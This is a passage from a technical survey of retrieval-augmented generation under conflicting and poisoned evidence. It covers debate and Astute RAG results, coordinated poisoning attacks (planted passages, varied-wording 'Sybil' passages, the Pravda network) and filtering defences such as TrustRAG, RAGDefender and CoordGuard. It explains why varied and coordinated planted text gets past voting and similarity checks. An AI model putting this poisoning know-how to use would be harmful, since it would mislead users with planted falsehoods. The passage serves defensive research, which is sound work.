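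Some of the debate method's lead may come from the set-up. Its aggregator and the single prompt both had the worked example about Michael Jordan, which Astute RAG lacked. That example included a false birth year, so it closely resembled the RAMDocs questions. The GPT-4o-mini scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of only 200 questions, but a 12-point loss is too large to dismiss even with a sample of that size.

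A method that selects one answer fails by design on ambiguous questions. Suppose a search for Michael Jordan's year of birth returns three pages about the basketball player and one about the computer scientist. The model's memory will probably add support for the basketball player's year, since he is more famous. The scientist's page then looks like a poorly supported error, even though it is correct.

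The researchers changed the instruction to ask for every well-supported answer, but the earlier steps still treated the groups as rivals and scored them by agreement. A more thorough change would have the model first identify the person or thing each group is about. Groups about different people could then each supply an answer, and only groups about the same person would compete.

Two further tests with Llama 3.3 70B show how the amount of support affects the results. In the first, each of 200 questions had two correct answers and no false or irrelevant documents. One answer always had one supporting document, while the other had between one and three. As the imbalance grew, both the single prompt and Astute RAG became more likely to leave out the less common answer, and the single prompt's score fell by up to 8%. The debate method changed less because one copy of the model always answers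 from the lone document.

In the second test, each of the two correct answers had one supporting document, and the researchers added up to three documents supporting a false answer. The scores of the single prompt and Astute RAG both fell by 46%. The debate method also lost accuracy but stayed ahead. Protecting a lone correct document partly conflicts with resisting several false ones, because the number of supporting documents alone does not establish whether a minority answer is correct.

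Most of the debate method's advantage seems to come from combining the separate answers well, not from additional rounds of debate. On FaithEval, the aggregator raised accuracy by 19 points, while the additional rounds raised it by 5.3. On RAMDocs, precision (the share of given answers that were correct) was 67.4% after one round with the aggregator and 68.6% after three.

Later work with RAMDocs points to other weaknesses. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapts the set to conflicts between Chinese and English documents. Its method extracts an answer from each document, then groups the answers with a fixed program. This beat a single call to the model on the original test documents, but those were so regular that simple rules scored perfectly. On more natural wording, the method did worse than a single call because it often failed to extract the right answer from a document. *Global Consistency Repair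 for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) used RAMDocs to test newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When asked directly which extracts conflicted, models tended to discard too many. Locating the conflicts step by step preserved more of the useful extracts.

### Reruns on newer models

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PURPOSE*, reran both methods between February and April 2026. Their subject was deliberate attack, but they also measured accuracy with nothing planted. They used 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, with five passages per question. These are averages over the three sets:

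| Model | Ordinary RAG | Astute RAG | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7% | 88.3% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.3% | 87.0% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.7% | 91.3% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.7% | 88.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 65.0% | 89.3% | 59.3% |

Astute RAG beat ordinary RAG in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-5.2 on HotpotQA, where Astute RAG scored 78% and ordinary RAG scored 85%. The average gain was nearly 12 points, about twice the gain on the larger models in 2024. The scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024, because the newer test used passages from fixed collections instead of Google and had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge the answers by meaning.

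The larger gain does not necessarily mean that newer models are better at comparing groups. On Natural Questions, all five models scored 89% or 90% with Astute RAG, although their scores with ordinary RAG ranged from 60% to 77%, possibly because they all know most of the answers and the recall step lets them use that knowledge. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) warns that when models can answer most of a benchmark from memory, the scores mainly reflect what they know, not how well they use retrieval. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report no memory-only scores for comparison. The result is good evidence that the whole procedure helps current models on familiar questions, but it does not show how much the grouping contributes.

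The debate method did much worse in this rerun. It scored below ordinary RAG in 13 of the 15 combinations, even though the judge accepted responses that gave the correct answer as one of two possibilities. *Architecture Matters* reports a similar failure with GPT-5-mini on 921 questions from Natural Questions where the search had found the right evidence. The debate method answered 56.6% correctly, compared with 92.0% for ordinary RAG. It offered competing answers without choosing between them in 29.6% of its responses and reached no definite answer in another 11.7%.

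That version let the copies of the model read one another's answers, as the published code does, instead of the aggregator's summary, which may have lowered the score. But two separate teams found the same weakness on questions with one expected answer. The design that preserves a second correct answer to an ambiguous question may also preserve doubts when the question is unambiguous. For developers whose users mostly ask for a single fact, the evidence favours Astute RAG. If users often ask about names that refer to more than one person or thing, it makes sense to test both methods on those questions before choosing.

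## Why coordinated misinformation gets through

Astute RAG does well on ordinary search results because unintentional errors tend to differ from one another. Coordinated poisoning removes that advantage, since planted passages can agree with each other at least as well as genuine ones do.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Suppose a passage states a particular answer with probability 0.7 if the answer is true and 0.1 if it is false. One such passage multiplies the odds in favour of the answer by 0.7/0.1 = 7. Three passages by authors who worked independently multiply the odds by 7 × 7 × 7 = 343. If one author wrote all three, the odds rise only by a factor of 7, because someone who has stated the answer once will state it again, so the second and third passages add no evidence.

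An answer that starts with a probability of 9% (odds of 1 to 10) rises to 97% after three independent passages support it, but only to 41% if the same author wrote all three.

A system rarely knows which case it is dealing with. If c is the probability that one author wrote all three passages, the factor is

[0.7c + 0.7³(1 − c)] / [0.1c + 0.1³(1 − c)].

| Chance of a single author (c) | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
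|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 343 | 174 | 35 | 10 | 7 |

A 1% chance of a single author halves the value of the agreement, and a 10% chance removes nine-tenths of it. More passages do not help. With c still at 10%, ten agreeing passages multiply the odds by about 10, less than three do. Ten independent authors would all state the same true answer only about 3% of the time, so perfect agreement among ten suggests a single author.

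Even the factor of 7 is correct only if the author is honest but sometimes mistaken. An attacker would write the same three passages whether the answer was true or false, so the passages are no evidence either way and the factor is 1.

RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and Astute RAG do not estimate c. Isolating the passages, so that the model reads each one separately, does not solve the problem either, because three of them may still have the same author.

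### From one in a million to three in five

The Natural Questions collection that Zhou and colleagues used contains 2,681,468 passages. Three planted passages are about one in a million of that collection, but if they all rank high enough, they are three of the five passages that the model reads. The retriever is working as intended when it selects them, because the attacker wrote them to match the question. They therefore compete only with the few genuine passages on the same point, and an obscure subject may have just one or two.

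Li and colleagues measured how often such an attack produces a majority. They took 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and had Qwen2.5-7B choose a plausible wrong answer to each, then write three encyclopedia-style passages supporting it in different words. For each question, they added the three planted passages to 50 genuine ones found by keyword search, and a second retriever selected the top five. Over four runs, at least one planted passage reached the top five in 94.1% of cases, and all three did in 52.9%.

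This set-up helps the attacker, because the planted passages skip the keyword search. When the researchers put them into the full collection instead, at least one reached the top five in 76.6% of cases and all three in only 19.9%. When at least one did, the attack was almost as effective as before, with ordinary RAG giving the attacker's answer to 51.3% of those questions, compared with 57.6% in the main test. Over all the targeted questions, the rates were roughly 40% with the full collection and 55% in the main test.

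Fast search can make the problem slightly worse. Large collections usually rely on approximate search, which misses some genuine passages but seldom misses one written to match the question. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, calculate that when one passage in five is planted, their fastest setting would raise its effective share from 20% to about 26%.

### The same attack on a familiar and an obscure question

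The standard PoisonedRAG test set includes the question "Which ocean did the *Titanic* sink in?", and the attacker's answer is the Pacific. The second column below follows an invented search for that question through Astute RAG. The third column does the same for an obscure question, the year a village bridge opened. The correct year is 1931, and the attacker's answer is 1913.

| Step | The *Titanic* | The village bridge |
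|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Three planted passages, one genuine passage with the answer, one irrelevant | The same |
| Recall | The model writes that the ship sank in the North Atlantic | The model writes "I don't know" |
| Grouping | North Atlantic: memory and one passage. Pacific: three passages | 1931: one passage. 1913: three passages |
| Selection | Probably the North Atlantic | Almost certainly 1913 |

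If the model treats the planted passages as independent, they multiply the odds for the Pacific by 343, while the genuine passage multiplies the odds for the North Atlantic by 7, leaving the Pacific ahead by 49 to 1. The model's memory must therefore count for more than two further independent passages (7 × 7 = 49) to make the North Atlantic the more likely answer. A capable model may well give its memory that much weight for a fact as well known as this one, but Astute RAG has no fixed weights to guarantee it.

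In the bridge example, the model has no knowledge of its own to weigh against the retrieved passages. The planted passages outnumber the others and are probably more thorough, since the attacker wrote each one to answer the question in full. Because their wording differs, they also look like confirmation from several sources. As with the minor novelist's birth year, the model can carry out every step correctly and still give the wrong answer.

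A simple vote gives the wrong answer to both questions, by three votes to one.

### How voting performs against three planted passages

Li and colleagues tested versions of RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG against their attack, with Qwen2.5-7B answering from five passages. When at least one planted passage was retrieved, the two defences cut the attack success rate only from 57.6% to 51.2%. They also lowered clean accuracy from 32.8% to 21.6%.

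The poison count made a large difference. The middle column below gives the results for the voting defences. The last column comes from a separate test of ordinary RAG, in which the researchers kept the question and the genuine evidence fixed and changed only the number of planted passages:

| Poison count | Attack success with voting | Attack success with ordinary RAG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.8% | 48.4% |
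| 2 | 51.9% | 54.3% |
| 3 | 59.1% | 57.8% |

The columns cover different samples, so small differences between them mean little. Voting seems to halve the success rate of a single planted passage but to do almost nothing against two or three. Two planted passages that agree are not a majority, but they can still be the largest group if the three genuine passages are irrelevant or give different answers.

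The two defences also gave identical answers to every question, because when short answers either match or differ, the largest set without contradictions is the set with the most votes. The experiment therefore tested one voting rule. It did not cover RobustRAG's keyword and decoding methods, or the long answers for which ReliabilityRAG's contradiction test was designed.

The same pattern appeared in other settings. When the planted passages had to get through the keyword search, they seldom formed a majority, and voting reduced attack success from 51.3% to 41.7%. With the newer Qwen3.5-9B, voting reduced it from 52.8% to 47.7%. On HotpotQA, attack success was slightly higher with RobustRAG (75.1%) than with ordinary RAG (73.5%).

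### Why the certificates still hold

These failures do not contradict the certificates, which cover only questions where the genuine passages give the correct answer a large enough lead. With five passages, the requirements for a majority vote are strict:

| Planted passages | Genuine passages left | Lead needed among them | What that requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | At least 2 | For example, two correct answers and no wrong ones |
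| 2 | 3 | At least 3 | All three give the correct answer |
| 3 | 2 | At least 4 | Impossible |

With three planted passages, no question can have a certificate. With two, a certificate requires every remaining passage to give the correct answer, which must be rare in this test, since ordinary RAG answered only a third of the questions correctly even without an attack. The attack's 22.8% success rate with one planted passage is also consistent with the proof, because the correct answer did not have a lead of two among the genuine passages for the questions where the attack succeeded.

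ReliabilityRAG's guarantees are just as demanding. They hold only if at most one passage in five is planted, or if the contradiction test is perfect and genuine passages never conflict.

A developer who reads that a defence "tolerates" a certain number of planted passages should therefore check how many the retriever might return, and for what share of real questions the genuine passages agree strongly enough for the defence to work. Neither depends on the size of the collection.

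### Astute RAG when most passages are planted

Zhou and colleagues tested Astute RAG against the PoisonedRAG attack with between one and five of the five passages planted. These are the attack success rates on Natural Questions:

| Planted passages out of five | GPT-4o, ordinary RAG | GPT-4o, Astute RAG | Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary RAG | Llama 3.1 8B, Astute RAG | Mistral Nemo 12B, ordinary RAG | Mistral Nemo 12B, Astute RAG |
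|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 6% | 73% | 11% | 51% | 10% |
| 2 | 49% | 16% | 93% | 18% | 62% | 19% |
| 3 | 60% | 20% | 97% | 19% | 79% | 24% |
| 4 | 69% | 21% | 98% | 24% | 84% | 32% |
| 5 | 80% | 24% | 98% | 29% | 88% | 46% |

Astute RAG did far better than ordinary RAG in every row. It also did better than RobustRAG. With three planted passages, RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer to 54–63% of the questions, depending on the model.

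The last row indicates that the protection comes from the model's memory. When all five passages are planted, comparing them with one another cannot help, because no genuine passage is left and only the text the model has recalled contradicts the attacker's answer. GPT-4o still answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 81% when no passages were planted. With RobustRAG, which makes no explicit use of memory, it answered 1% correctly.

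The protection therefore depends on how well the model knows the subject. GPT-4o probably knew most of these answers, but results with private documents or this week's news are likely to be closer to the bridge example.

Attack success also varied between question sets. With all five passages planted, it ranged from 24% for GPT-4o on Natural Questions and MS MARCO to 73% for Llama 3.1 8B on MS MARCO. The 73% figure is doubtful. All eleven numbers that Zhou and colleagues give for that model and question set are identical to those they give for InstructRAG with the same model on HotpotQA, so one row is probably a copying error. The next-highest rate is 61%, for Mistral Nemo on HotpotQA. GPT-4o also did worse on HotpotQA, at 35%, perhaps because a model is less likely to remember an answer that combines several facts.

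In automated fact-checking, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *ADMIT* that voting passage by passage often made poisoning more effective. Grouping the passages worked better but still failed in some cases.

### When several models agree on a false answer

Another way to look for agreement is to ask several models. In TriShieldRAG, Mohanty and colleagues put the same retrieved passages to three models from different companies: Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 3B. They reasoned that models with different training would make different mistakes. To test this, they chose the five passages for each of 100 Natural Questions themselves, so that they controlled how many were planted:

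| Planted passages out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2% | 13% | 42% | 60% | 81% | 99% |
| Agreement among the models | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Agreement among the models was 0.96 when every passage was planted and 0.94 when none were, so it cannot distinguish a fully poisoned set of passages from a clean one. Almost all the answers were false in the first case, while almost none were the one the attacker wanted in the second. The models were trained separately, but they all made the same mistake because they were all given the same false text.

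Mohanty and colleagues overstate their result when they describe agreement as "anti-correlated" with correctness. From zero to four planted passages, agreement and correctness fell together, and only the last case broke the pattern. Low agreement can still be a useful warning that the passages conflict, but high agreement shows only that they are consistent with one another.

TriShieldRAG treats disagreement between models as a warning, which also caused errors. When the models' answers differed, the system dropped the passage it rated least trustworthy and searched again. With no planted passages, this removed a genuine passage for 11 of the 100 questions, often because the models had worded the same fact differently. When all five passages were planted, the models' answers usually agreed, so the warning was seldom triggered. On several questions with conflicting passages, Claude answered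 correctly but the other two models outvoted it.

The stage that ranks passages by trust began to favour planted passages when they made up 21% of the total on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO. The researchers had expected the system to work as long as planted passages were a minority. The stage ranks passages higher when they are consistent with the others. Passages written to support one claim probably resemble each other more than genuine pages do, because genuine pages cover different aspects of a subject. If so, a minority of coordinated passages can look more consistent than the genuine ones.

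### Why different wording makes an attack stronger

Models seem less likely to accept an attacker's planted passages when they are obvious copies of each other. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) compared near-identical planted passages with ones that made the same claim in different words. "Sybil" is the security term for one party posing as many.

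They gave Qwen2.5-72B ten passages for each of 500 questions. Six were planted, two supported the correct answer and two were filler. The responses fell into four categories:

| Response | Near-identical copies | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| Declined to answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Some other answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

Varying the wording of the planted passages made the attacker's answer nearly six times as common, even though the claim and the number of passages stayed the same. The attacker's answer replaced refusals and other errors, while correct answers did not become rarer. One explanation is that the model gives less weight to obviously repeated text but treats varied text as coming from separate sources. Varied wording is weak evidence of separate sources, though, because an attacker can use a language model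 to rewrite a passage in seconds.

The varied passages shared about a third of their words on average. A filter for passages with at least 60% overlap caught every group of copies and none of the varied groups.

Lee and Kim also tested all five of their models (7 to 120 billion parameters) with passages that had to compete for a place among the ten. The attack raised the share of responses giving the attacker's answer by 13.5 to 20.9 percentage points, and the larger models were not clearly safer.

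Li and colleagues also had their three planted passages give different reasons for the same false answer. With ordinary RAG, this raised attack success from 55.8% to 67.8%. Separate lines of evidence that reach the same conclusion are normally a good sign, and fabricating them was more persuasive than repetition.

### The Pravda network and the dispute over its effect

The best-documented campaign of this kind on the open web is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 through "seemingly independent websites", according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

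A single statement can therefore appear on dozens of sites and spread beyond them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia's references, in user-written corrections on X, and in chatbot answers. If a retriever returned one of the sites, a Wikipedia article citing another and a post linking to a third, they would look like three independent sources even though they had the same origin.

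In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. It attributed this to "LLM grooming", which means publishing false claims so that language models will pick them up in training or through search.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed both the figure and the explanation. They objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had counted answers that repeated a claim to flag it as false. In their own test, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site.

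Nearly all of those links appeared in answers to narrow questions about details the mainstream press had not covered. The researchers attribute them to data voids, which are subjects with so few reliable pages that a search returns whatever exists. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

That argument is stronger against seeding through training than against seeding through search. False claims absorbed in training might affect a model's answers on many subjects, but planted pages affect an answer only if they reach the top few results, which is most likely where genuine pages are few. A successful attack on retrieval would therefore produce the same pattern as a data void. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose, for example by inventing an event that no reliable outlet would have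 reason to mention. Lawfare similarly attributes some chatbot errors to gaps that false stories happened to fill and others to deliberate attempts at corruption.

The cause makes little difference to a system that groups passages, because in both cases several pages support the false claim and few or none support the correction.

### Later measurements of state-linked sources

More recent studies give very different rates, mainly because they asked different questions and counted different things. *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (Desmarais, 2025) describes a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British think tank. *Дослідження* (InternetUA, 2026) covers a study in which Demos, another British think tank, looked at claims from a Russian foundation under EU sanctions. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI deliberately chose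 subjects without mainstream coverage. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election.

| Study | Subject of the questions | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | The war in Ukraine | Answers linking to Russian state sources | Almost 1 in 5 |
| Demos | Claims by the sanctioned foundation | Answers supporting or amplifying the claims | About 1 in 6 |
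| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Answers repeating the claims | About 7 in 10 |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election, asked in Russian | Answers citing hostile-state sources | 34.6% |

An answer can cite an unreliable source without being false. The answers about Latvia were generally factual, even though many cited state-linked sources. In the Demos study, 52% of answers rebutted the foundation's claims, while 31% used its narratives without mentioning where they came from.

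The Latvian results also complicate the dispute over causes. Assistants cited hostile-state sources in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rate did not rise before the election, although a coordinated campaign might have raised it, and the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. A shortage of reliable pages does not explain the results either, because the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame the way the assistants choose their sources. Most of the hostile citations were to openly state-run media and institutions, which a developer can identify by name.

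GDI's results are the closest to the bridge example. GDI tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on stories that Kremlin-aligned sites were promoting and few others had covered. Both models repeated the contested claim in about 70% of 128 answers. When repeating it, Mistral presented the claim as true 48% of the time and Claude 28%.

False stories can also persist after being corrected. Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, describe fake videos from March 2026 in which two rock stars appeared to criticise Armenia's prime minister. Fact-checkers exposed the videos, but when the journalists asked four chatbots in three languages months later whether internationally known artists had criticised him, 11 of the 24 answers were yes. The videos may not explain all 11, since one answer named a different musician, for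 whom the journalists could find no such criticism.

Blocking known sites may not be enough. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), possibly because the same claims were also available on sites missing from the list. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

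One of Claude's answers in the same study shows a more promising approach, which is to treat several reports with the same origin as one source. GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Russian state media had reported the capture, and Mistral stated it as fact in some of its answers. Claude attributed the claim to the Russian Defence Ministry, noted that every report it had found led back to that ministry, and said it could find no independent confirmation.

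## Filtering coordinated passages before the answers are compared

Claude could treat several reports about Volnoye as one because they all named the same ministry. Planted passages seldom name a common source, but their wording may still be evidence of one. Someone who writes three passages to support the same false answer to a question tends to write similar texts. Several defences check for this similarity and remove the suspicious passages before the model compares any answers.

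*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) measured the effect on MS MARCO using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The similarity averaged 0.976 between planted passages and 0.309 between genuine ones.

A gap that wide would make filtering easy, but it is partly a result of how the test was set up. Each question came with one genuine passage that contained the answer and several that were only loosely related. Genuine passages that all state the same fact are much closer together, which causes most of the problems described below.

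### TrustRAG's two clusters

The filter in Zhou and colleagues' TrustRAG starts with K-means, a standard clustering method. It picks two centre points, assigns each passage's vector to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. Planted passages usually end up in the same cluster because, in the attacks Zhou and colleagues studied, a model wrote them all from one prompt and any later tuning kept them close to the original text.

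K-means always returns two clusters, even when nobody has planted anything, so TrustRAG needs a second check before it removes one. It uses ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording based on the longest series of words that two texts contain in the same order. If that series has L words and the texts have x and y words, then

R = L/x, P = L/y, and ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P),

where β sets the balance between R and P. "The bridge opened in 1913" and "The old bridge opened again in 1913" share a series of five words, so with β = 1 the score is 0.83. TrustRAG removes a cluster whose passages overlap heavily and keeps one whose passages do not. The model then consolidates what is left with its own recollections, much as in Astute RAG.

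The table shows how well the filter worked on Natural Questions, with and without the wording check. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of removed passages that were planted with the share of planted passages that the filter removed.

| Planted passages out of five | F1 with check | Genuine passages kept | F1 without check | Genuine passages kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 85.0% | – | 52.6% |
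| 1 | 3.1 | 86.2% | 35.8 | 54.8% |
| 2 | 84.9 | 89.0% | 64.4 | 68.3% |
| 3 | 94.3 | 91.5% | 72.0 | 69.0% |
| 4 | 92.6 | 92.0% | 83.9 | 93.0% |
| 5 | 97.5 | – | 91.3 | – |

A single planted passage almost always gets through the filter. With no similar passage to form a tight cluster with, it is grouped by K-means with genuine passages on the same subject. Those passages share little wording, so the check leaves the cluster alone. Dropping the check raises F1 to 35.8, but the filter then removes nearly half of the genuine passages. Zhou and colleagues chose to leave single planted passages to the later stage, which uses the model's own knowledge.

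Even when there was no attack, the filter removed 15% of the genuine passages on Natural Questions, 18% on HotpotQA and 29% on MS MARCO.

The wording check may explain why the filter did much worse in Li and colleagues' retest than in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The passages planted in the retest varied in wording, which lowers ROUGE-L without changing the message.

### Estimating how many passages are planted

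Kim and colleagues' own defence, RAGDefender, first estimates the number of planted passages and then decides which ones they are. For questions that one passage can answer, it works as follows:

1. A clustering program divides the passages into two clusters.
2. The program finds the five most distinctive words in the whole set and counts the passages that contain at least three of them.
3. If no more than half of the passages do, the estimate N is the size of the smaller cluster. Otherwise it is the size of the larger one.
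4. The program lists the most similar pairs of passages, taking as many pairs as N passages can form, which is N(N − 1)/2.
5. Each passage scores the sum of its squared similarities in those pairs, and the program removes the N passages with the highest scores.

RAGDefender needs both the clustering and the pair ranking. With 30 planted passages to five genuine ones, attack success averaged 34% when Kim and colleagues used only the clustering, 52% when they used only the pair ranking, and 5% when they used both. With 20 planted passages, RAGDefender cut attack success on Gemini from 89% to 2%, while RobustRAG left it at 69%. RAGDefender makes no extra calls to a language model.

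Every cluster contains at least one passage, so this version always removes at least one. Gemini's clean accuracy on Natural Questions fell by only 2%, but again most of the genuine passages in that test were only loosely related to the question, so they rarely formed a close pair. Kim and colleagues also found that performance could be inconsistent with more than ten retrieved passages.

Dekel and colleagues retested RAGDefender with Llama 8B. With one planted passage among five on HotpotQA, it raised attack success from 68% to 70% and lowered accuracy from 15% to 10%. With two planted passages, it cut attack success from 77% to 32%.

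### How CoordGuard links passages

CoordGuard, by Li and colleagues, compares vectors instead of words, and it also takes account of the question. Let s_i be the similarity between passage i and the question, and S_ij the similarity between passages i and j. The weight of a pair is

W_ij = S_ij × min(s_i, s_j),

that is, the similarity of the two passages multiplied by the weaker of their two similarities to the question. A pair gets a high weight only if both passages are close to the question as well as to each other. Two similar pages on some side issue do not count for much.

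Weights vary from one question to another, so CoordGuard measures each against the others in the same search:

Z_ij = (W_ij − median) / MAD.

The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the weights from their median. CoordGuard links two passages when Z is above 1. Passages connected by links, directly or through other passages, form a component. If there are no links, the filter changes nothing.

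If there are several components, CoordGuard picks the one with the highest score:

score = (average S within the component) × (average s) × ln(1 + number of passages).

### A five-passage example

In the village bridge example, passages A, B and C are planted and give its opening year as 1913. D is a genuine page that gives the correct year, 1931, and E is a genuine page about the river. Their similarity scores to the question, invented for illustration, are 0.90 for A and B, 0.80 for C and D, and 0.60 for E.

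| Pair | Similarity of the passages | Weaker similarity to the question | Weight W | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 2.25 |
| A–C | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1.83 |
| B–C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| A–D | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| C–D | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| B–D | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.52 | −0.17 |
| D–E | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 | −0.50 |
| A–E | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 | −1.00 |
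| C–E | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 | −1.00 |
| B–E | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.39 | −1.25 |

The median weight is 0.54 and the MAD is 0.12. Only the three pairs of planted passages have a Z above 1, so A, B and C form a component. D and E are fairly similar to each other, but E has little to do with the question, so the pair's weight is low. The component's score is 0.917 × 0.867 × ln 4 ≈ 1.10. If CoordGuard removes the component, the model reads D and E and can answer 1931.

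RAGDefender would remove the same three passages if it estimated that three were planted. If it estimated two, it would remove only A and C, leaving B, which contradicts D.

The calculation does not depend on which year is right. Suppose instead that A, B and C are genuine pages that correctly give 1931, and D is a planted page that contains the false date 1913. The similarities could be the same, in which case CoordGuard would remove the three correct pages and keep the false one.

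### Always removing the component, or using a threshold

CoordGuard can remove the component every time it finds one, or only when the score is above a threshold. A developer can set the threshold using clean searches, without examples of attacks. If 80% of clean searches score below 1.05, for example, a threshold of 1.05 makes the filter act on about 20% of clean questions. At that threshold, the filter would also remove the component in the bridge example.

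These are the results on Natural Questions with Qwen2.5-7B. Attack success covers only questions where the retriever returned at least one planted passage. Contriever also selected the five passages, and e5 is a separate program.

| Setting | Encoder | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Always remove | e5 | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Always remove | Contriever | 25.4% | 21.1% |
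| Threshold that keeps clean accuracy above 30% | Contriever | 30.2% | 26.7% |
| Threshold above 80% of clean scores | Contriever | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| Threshold above 95% of clean scores | Contriever | 33.0% | 44.4% |

Always removing the component with e5 gave the strongest protection, but it lowered clean accuracy by 13.6 points. The filter removed passages for about 90% of clean questions, typically two or three of the five. Setting the threshold above 80% of clean scores lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points, which could be chance, and still removed over two-fifths of the attacks.

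Accuracy under attack was 15.8% without a filter, 20.0% with constant removal using e5, and 21.2% with the 80% threshold. Constant removal gains 4.2 points on attacked questions but loses 13.6 on clean ones, so it raises overall accuracy only if more than about three-quarters of questions are under attack. The threshold raises overall accuracy if more than about one question in five is under attack.

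Li and colleagues also describe a way to set the threshold from a chosen rate of false alarms. With n clean searches for comparison, they calculate

p = (1 + number of clean searches with at least as high a score) / (n + 1)

and remove the component if p is no more than α. If 9 of 500 clean searches score as high as the current one, p is 10/501, or about 0.02. At α = 0.10, the filter acted on about 10% of clean questions and 51% of attacked ones. The rate holds only while new questions resemble those used for comparison, so a developer has to repeat the calculation after changing the retriever, the encoder, the document collection or the number of passages.

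Always removing the component is a poor choice for long lists. With 20 retrieved passages, every question had a component, and the filter discarded 15.8 passages on average. Clean accuracy fell from 20.4% to 12.1%.

### What the filter detects

Li and colleagues checked whether the benefit came simply from giving the model less text. On the questions where CoordGuard found a component, attack success was 13.8%. It was 46.9% when they removed the same number of passages at random and 57.1% when they removed those least related to the question, so the choice of passages matters. The exact score matters much less, since picking the largest component instead gave 14.4%.

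Attack success with the filter also depends on the number of planted passages. Li and colleagues kept the question and the genuine evidence fixed and found attack success of 21.3% with one planted passage, 6.7% with two and 8.1% with three. Without the filter, attack success with one planted passage was 48.4%. When nothing was planted, the model gave the attacker's answer in 6.4% of cases, close to the rates for two and three passages.

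They explain the weaker result by noting that a single planted passage does not form a component. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the filter halved the attack's success, which it could hardly have done without sometimes removing the planted passage. Presumably the planted passage often linked with a genuine one close to the question, and the filter removed both.

Giving the planted passages different reasons for the same false answer strengthens the attack on ordinary RAG, but it barely changed the filtered rate (14.4%, compared with 15.1%). When each passage supported a different wrong answer, components still formed for 94% of questions. CoordGuard therefore responds to passages that stay close to the subject of the question, whether or not they agree.

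That makes the filter hard to evade by varying the argument, but it also makes honest passages harder to tell from coordinated ones, because honest passages about one person or event are also close to the question and to one another. Across seven encoders, an attacked search had a 66% to 74% chance of scoring higher than a clean one, where guessing would give 50%.

For 80% of the clean Natural Questions that the filter spoiled, the component it removed consisted of the only passages supporting the answer. Near-identical copies accounted for only 1%, so removing duplicates first would not help. On HotpotQA, where the evidence for an answer usually comes from pages on different subjects, constant removal lowered clean accuracy by only 1.6 points and cut attack success from 73.5% to 30.9%.

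An attacker who knows about the filter can weaken it somewhat. When the researchers asked for less closely coordinated passages, attack success with constant removal was 29.0%. Choosing the lowest-scoring passages from several candidates raised attack success from 18.0% to 21.9%. The researchers did not test an attacker who optimised the passages against the complete system.

### Recovering the correct answer

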